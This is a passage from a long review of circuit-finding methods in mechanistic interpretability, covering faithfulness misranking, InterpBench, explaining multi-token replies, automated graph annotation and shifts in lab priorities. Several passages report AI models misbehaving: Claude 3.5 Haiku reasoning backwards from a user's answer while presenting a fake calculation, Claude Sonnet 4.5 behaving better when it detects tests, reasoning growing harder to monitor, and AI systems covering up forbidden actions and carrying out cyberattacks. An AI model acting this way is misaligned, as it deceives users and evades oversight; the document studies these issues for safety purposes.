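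Another experiment supports studying single prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, 256 sparse autoencoder features recurred in at least half of the IOI circuits, yet removing them all left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name vary by prompt. The comparison is uneven because each prompt's own set was several times larger, but averaging over prompts could still miss what determines a particular answer.

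### When two scoring methods disagree

Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Part of the disagreement may come from the direction of patching. EAP-IG estimates the effect of corrupting part of a normal run, while Li and Subramani used RelP to estimate the effect of restoring part of a corrupted one. These can give different results when components are redundant or depend on each other. RelP's component circuits also seem worse, since removing them took away only 11% more of the model's accuracy than removing random components did, compared with 56% for EAP-IG.

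This explanation doesn't work for neurons. The two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by just 0.16, but removing either did about the same damage. It seems that a model can have quite different sets of important neurons for the same task, and that each method finds only some of them.

Wu and Barez use EAP-IG throughout. Running their search with another scoring method would show which edges appear in both circuits. Agreement would be reassuring, although two gradient-based methods could miss the same edges.

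### When the score prefers the worse circuit

All these tests rely on the assumption that a more faithful circuit is a better one. The assumption fails when the more faithful of two circuits of the same size reproduces the model's answers less often than the other on new prompts, which Geng and colleagues call misranking.

Misranking rates for the four search methods tested ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, with EAP-IG's the highest. Two other ways of calculating faithfulness produced rates in a similar range, so the problem isn't specific to one formula.

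Misranking also occurred in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the circuits were created without a search, by swapping some edges or heads in published circuits for others. Setting the edges outside the circuit to zero made misranking much worse. On the task about a war's end year, this misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

They attribute misranking partly to context distortion, the effect of the artificial signals that a circuit receives during the test. Suppose a model's logit difference is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Route A contributes 4 of the 5 points, but only if it receives a background signal from outside the circuit. Route B is a minor shortcut that contributes 1 point and needs no other input. Corrupting the background signal cuts route A's contribution to a fifth:

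| | Circuit with route A | Circuit with route B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact model | 4 | 1 |
| Score with all outside edges corrupted | 0.8 | 1 |
| Score with the background signal restored | 4 | 1 |

The usual test prefers route B, although the model relies mainly on route A. Restoring one signal reverses the preference.

Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of 100 misrankings by restoring some of the model's own signals, and the reversals held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of edges was enough, typically just 17 edges into one component.

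This is good evidence that the artificial context can change which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that context explains most misranking, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and selected only misranked pairs. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

Defenders of faithfulness have two other replies. First, if route A can't work without the background signal, the edge carrying that signal arguably belongs in the circuit, so the low score correctly reveals an omission. Second, when the outside values came from real prompts, misranking typically made only a small difference, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points for circuits found by search. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate partly because many of its circuits were nearly equally good. On IOI, for example, its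 circuits agreed with the model 98% of the time on average.

Geng and colleagues measured agreement on new prompts while edges outside the circuit carried values from other prompts, so their standard for which circuit is better also depends on an artificial context. They acknowledge that this standard tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and can't show whether the circuit is the model's real mechanism.

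A useful check for query circuits would be to restore a few of the model's ordinary signals and rank Wu and Barez's ten candidates again.

### Testing the methods where the answer is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check a circuit against it. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers, each to contain a mechanism chosen in advance. Most carry out simple programs, and one performs a simplified version of IOI.

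To train a model, the researchers first assign each step of the program to particular heads or MLP blocks. They then run the program on one input, but replace the result of one step with the result that step gives on a second input. They make the same replacement in the transformer and penalise it if its output differs from the program's. For example, if a program adds two numbers and then doubles the total, changing the total from 5 to 7 should change the output of both the program and the transformer from 10 to 14.

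A circuit can pass many tests and still be incomplete, because components without an assigned step can also influence the output. The researchers therefore also replace the outputs of those components and penalise any change in the answer. Models trained without this second penalty gave the right outputs and responded correctly to changes in the assigned components, but other components still affected the result.

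On 16 of the InterpBench models, EAP-IG recovered the true edges about as well as ACDC, which tests edges directly. Plain EAP did poorly. This supports Wu and Barez's choice of EAP-IG, at least for averaged scores. They tested their own search only on ordinary pretrained models, where they couldn't check the edges it chose. Running the search on single inputs to the InterpBench models would show whether the circuit it picks from ten candidates contains more of the true edges than the other nine.

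Choosing the circuit that agrees most often with the model can also mean rejecting the true mechanism. Geng and colleagues tested circuits from InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known, by giving the edges outside each circuit values from other inputs. On one task, the true mechanism agreed with the model 97.8% of the time, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG agreed 100% of the time.

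The models are very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model. But success on them doesn't show that a method will work on a model that performs thousands of tasks with the same components. The built-in mechanisms also may not be fully confined to their circuits, because setting components outside the circuit to zero still affected the output.

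### Predicting an experiment before running it

The most convincing test of an explanation is a prediction that would probably be false if the explanation were wrong. Researchers can predict little from a list of edges beyond the result of running those edges, but with an account of what each part does, they can predict how altering that part will change the answer.

For example, if a certain attention head carries the sarcoidosis diagnosis to the final bracket, replacing its output with its output from a similar case about a back injury should make option B, the slipped disc, more likely relative to option A. If both options became less likely, or nothing changed, that would count against the explanation.

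Such an experiment needs controls, because any large disturbance may change an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets numerical thresholds for claims about how models explain their own answers. One threshold requires the top components to have at least twice the effect of random ones. In one case the ratio was 2.85, but it fell to 1.28 when the researchers scored the full sequence, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

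The researchers also ran a sham version of the experiment with an invalid answer option. Its effect was ten times as large as that of the real experiment, although it had nothing to do with the cue they were studying. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real intervention had a substantial effect, but the effect wasn't specific to the cue, so they rejected the claim for that model.

One control for the sarcoidosis question would be to patch other heads in the same way. Another would be to patch the chosen head from a case where only the patient's age differs. Neither should move the answer towards the slipped disc.

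Wu and Barez's gender-bias experiment is a step in this direction because they changed features in the full model instead of only running the circuit. But they didn't test what a particular edge or component does. Replacing Texas features with California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a stricter test.

A circuit with thousands of edges would need many such experiments, and AI agents might be able to run them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents that propose a role for each component and then design interventions to check it. Stronger models usually produced well-grounded hypotheses but had more trouble testing them, mainly because their plans were incomplete or their code failed. An agent's plausible description of a component is therefore a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

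| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit alone | These edges are enough, given this corrupted prompt | Whether the full model relies on them |
| Run the model without the circuit | The circuit probably contains something the answer needs | Whether most of its edges matter |
| Remove circuits for other tasks or questions | The circuit does something particular to this one | What it does |
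| Repeat with another scoring method | The shared edges don't depend on one method | Whether both methods make the same mistakes |
| Restore some of the model's ordinary signals | The circuit's ranking doesn't depend on one artificial context | Whether an untested circuit is better |
| Look for a mechanism built into a small model | The search method can find a true mechanism | Whether it can do so in a large model |
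| Predict the result of a new intervention | A part has the role the explanation gives it | The roles of parts nobody has tested |

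## From a one-token answer to a full reply

Nearly all the explanations described so far are for a single token, such as an option letter, and the largest language model that Wu and Barez explain this way has 8 billion parameters. Chatbot users rarely want just a letter. If someone types in the sarcoidosis case and asks what is wrong, the reply will probably run to hundreds of tokens, and the diagnosis will depend partly on what the model wrote earlier in the reply.

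### The step between two tokens

A model writes a reply one token at a time. After each pass, the software picks a token, usually at random but favouring likelier ones, and the model processes the text again with that token added. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes. In practice, the software stores the keys and values from earlier positions instead of recomputing them, which gives the same result.

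A circuit for the last token can include what the model computed at every earlier position, since attention heads can read from all of them. But it can't show why those positions contain the tokens they do. The logits at one position affect the next position only through the token sampled from them, and sampling isn't an edge in the graph. Sampling also has no useful gradient, because a small change to a logit usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally replaces it with another.

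Suppose a model writes one word of reasoning, either "steroids" or "age", and then a letter. With made-up numbers, its probabilities might be:

| | Original question | Corrupted question |
|---|---|---|
| It writes "steroids" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| It answers A after "steroids" | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| It answers A after "age" | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| It answers A overall | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The last row averages the probability of A over the two words. For the original question, the average is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.78, so the question raises the probability of A by 47 percentage points. But if the model happens to write "steroids", and a researcher looks for a circuit for the letter with that word included in the prompt, the figures to compare are 0.90 and 0.85. The question then seems to add only 5 points. The circuit will consist mostly of routes from "steroids" to A, so it will describe the last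 step correctly but miss most of what the patient's history contributed.

Letting the model generate text freely after the corrupted prompt doesn't solve this, because it will soon produce different words, and perhaps a different number of them, which leaves no matching positions to patch between.

One could instead score the whole reply by its log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The reply "steroids, A" has a probability of 0.72 after the original question and 0.085 after the corrupted one. The log-probabilities differ by 2.14, with 2.08 coming from "steroids" and 0.06 from "A". The score therefore correctly attributes nearly all of the question's influence to "steroids". Gradient methods can use this score because computing it requires only the finished text.

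However, it pools edges that serve different tokens, much as a capability circuit pools edges that serve different prompts. It also explains only one exact wording, although the model might have reached A just as easily after writing "prednisone" or a paragraph about blood supply. Explaining why the model chose A regardless of the wording would require averaging over many sampled replies.

Finding a separate circuit for each token would avoid the pooling. But for a 200-token reply, circuits of 5,000 edges each would contain a million entries in total. If each search took 132 seconds, as Wu and Barez's did for an astronomy question, finding all 200 circuits would take more than seven hours.

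### Explaining one token in a longer reply

Explaining only one important token in a reply takes less computation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues did this for some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. They asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and that multiplying it by 5 gave 4. The attribution graph linked 0.8 to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Haiku had apparently worked backwards from the user's answer, although it presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

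They also found that Haiku can prepare for words it hasn't written yet. Features for possible rhyme words were active before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, and changing them changed how the line ended. The explanation for a word may therefore lie several tokens before it.

In both cases, the researchers had to choose which token to examine. Grammar largely determines many of the tokens in a reply, so a sensible choice would be a token whose most likely alternative was also probable and would have led to a different conclusion.

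Some newer tools look at more than one token, but they don't trace a reply from start to finish. *ADAG* (2026), a system that describes attribution graphs automatically, traces back from the five highest logits by default, but these are all candidates for the same position in the reply. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which summarise a whole turn of a conversation. Such an average can show what a turn contained, but it loses the order of the steps, which an explanation of the model's reasoning would need.

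### Reading 5,000 edges

Even a circuit for a one-letter answer is hard to read. A circuit with 5,000 edges could include all 528 attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about nine inputs each. At ten seconds per edge, a person would need about 14 hours to read it, and would learn only which components are connected, for example that a head in layer 3 feeds the values of a head in layer 9.

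Feature descriptions make attribution graphs easier to read, but researchers still have to sort hundreds of features into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated this step in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* by giving a language model the descriptions and asking it to group the features. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. On questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method produced a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 prompts.

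The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because a language model has learned in training that Dallas is in Texas and could predict what the researchers hoped to find. One could check this by removing the Texas features from the list and counting how often the model still reports a Texas step.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of how a model continued Wikipedia text, then had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This seems like a good use of automation, since a wrong label wastes some of a reviewer's time but becomes a finding only if the reviewer accepts it.

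*ADAG* describes each group by what in the input activates it and by what it contributes to the output. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then combines the two descriptions. Using both helps because they can differ. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "is" in many sentences, which reveals little, but also make the names of capitals more likely in the output. The experiments cover questions about state capitals, harmful medical advice and addition, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the researchers repeated some of them in the larger Qwen3 32B.

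None of this transfers directly to query circuits, because their nodes have no fixed descriptions. Someone would have to work out what information each edge carries on a given prompt before a language model could group the edges.

### Agents that answer questions about a graph

*Circuit Oracle*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a group of AI agents to answer questions about a model's predictions. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and the agents search an attribution graph for the answer. They use software tools to read the graph and follow its edges from node to node, so they can trace a chain of several steps instead of judging each feature separately.

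The agents are ordinary language models with no extra training. For each kind of question, they receive a "skill", which consists of written instructions and any special tools the task needs, such as one that strengthens or weakens a feature in the model under study. Extending the system to a new kind of question therefore requires writing another skill but no training.

In one test, the agents had to detect spurious features in the circuits of probes. A probe meant to recognise a person's profession might partly respond to gender. In another test, the agents had to find the secret word in models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about the word but must not say it. On both tasks, *Circuit Oracle* did about as well as or better than methods that were designed for that task and didn't use the graph.

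This is encouraging, since a general system rarely matches specialised ones. But where the results were only comparable, they give little reason to build the graph. The agents may also have succeeded partly because they are capable language models. Testing the same agents with the same tools but without the graph would show how much the graph adds. Researchers can also check the answers in both tasks, but they have no known correct explanation of an ordinary reply to check against.

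In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model for this purpose. His organisation, Transluce, plans to train it on a large collection of experiments on another model, then on oversight tasks with verifiable answers. Users could ask it whether another model's written reasoning affects its answer or only justifies an answer already reached, the issue the cosine example raises. Transluce published this plan in July 2026, along with the steps it intends to take to test whether the approach works.

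### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed their priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete mechanistic accounts, partly because long replies are difficult to explain. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour the team now considers important, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and agents that act in complex environments.

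Researchers list several obstacles to explaining a full reply. Models represent concepts in superposition, sometimes across layers. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate for damaged parts, as GPT-2 Small does with its backup heads, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Sampling, multi-turn conversations and outside tools make the whole computation far more complicated than a single pass.

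Query circuits avoid the second obstacle because they consist of the original model's own parts. The other three still apply.

The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", concrete problems whose solution would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe, and tries the simplest methods first. In its main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests, but partly because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without finding a circuit, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research.

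This way of judging research poses a problem for query circuits. The DeepMind team says it learned little from reducing the errors of sparse autoencoders, because it didn't know what a lower but nonzero error meant in practice. It is just as unclear what an average NDF of 0.6 means in practice. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also counts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, including predicting what an intervention will do or finding a minimal edit to a prompt that changes the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Query circuits could be compared with other methods on the second task. For the sarcoidosis question, a researcher could use the circuit to predict which details of the case would change the answer if removed, then compare the predictions with those of someone who had only read the prompt.

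Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Understanding models fully has proved difficult, but translating their internal activity into text has been more tractable.

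Lindsey gives two pressing reasons for the change. First, reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out why, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. Query circuits are meant to answer similar questions about single cases, but these cases involve long sequences of actions by much larger models.

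Anthropic's method for translating activity into text works on one vector at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model's activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. For the sarcoidosis question, such a description might reveal that the vector at the final bracket represented steroids, but it wouldn't show whether the answer depended on that representation. Lindsey notes that tools of this kind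 aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The case for fuller accounts

Some researchers think taking the pragmatic approach means giving up too early. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on practical measures, only research that improves those measures will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. The post adds that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because one can't trace a description back to the part of the vector that led to it, and the description may be made up.

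A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects similarly that people rarely foresee how a major scientific discovery will be useful. Newton could hardly have planned mechanics around its applications, let alone ones due within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and calls it "one bet among several", so the disagreement is mostly about how many researchers should work on it.

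Another argument is that fuller accounts are closer than the laboratories think. Cammarata's essay and the tests by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire suggest that many neurons are readable as they are. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. This suggests that at least one large company is still interested in the idea, though it isn't evidence that Cammarata is right.

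If most neurons are readable, two of DeepMind's reasons are weaker. Superposition would be less of a problem, and researchers could avoid sparse autoencoders and their errors. But models would still compensate for damaged parts, and a model that wrote "steroids" on one run could still write "age" on the next.
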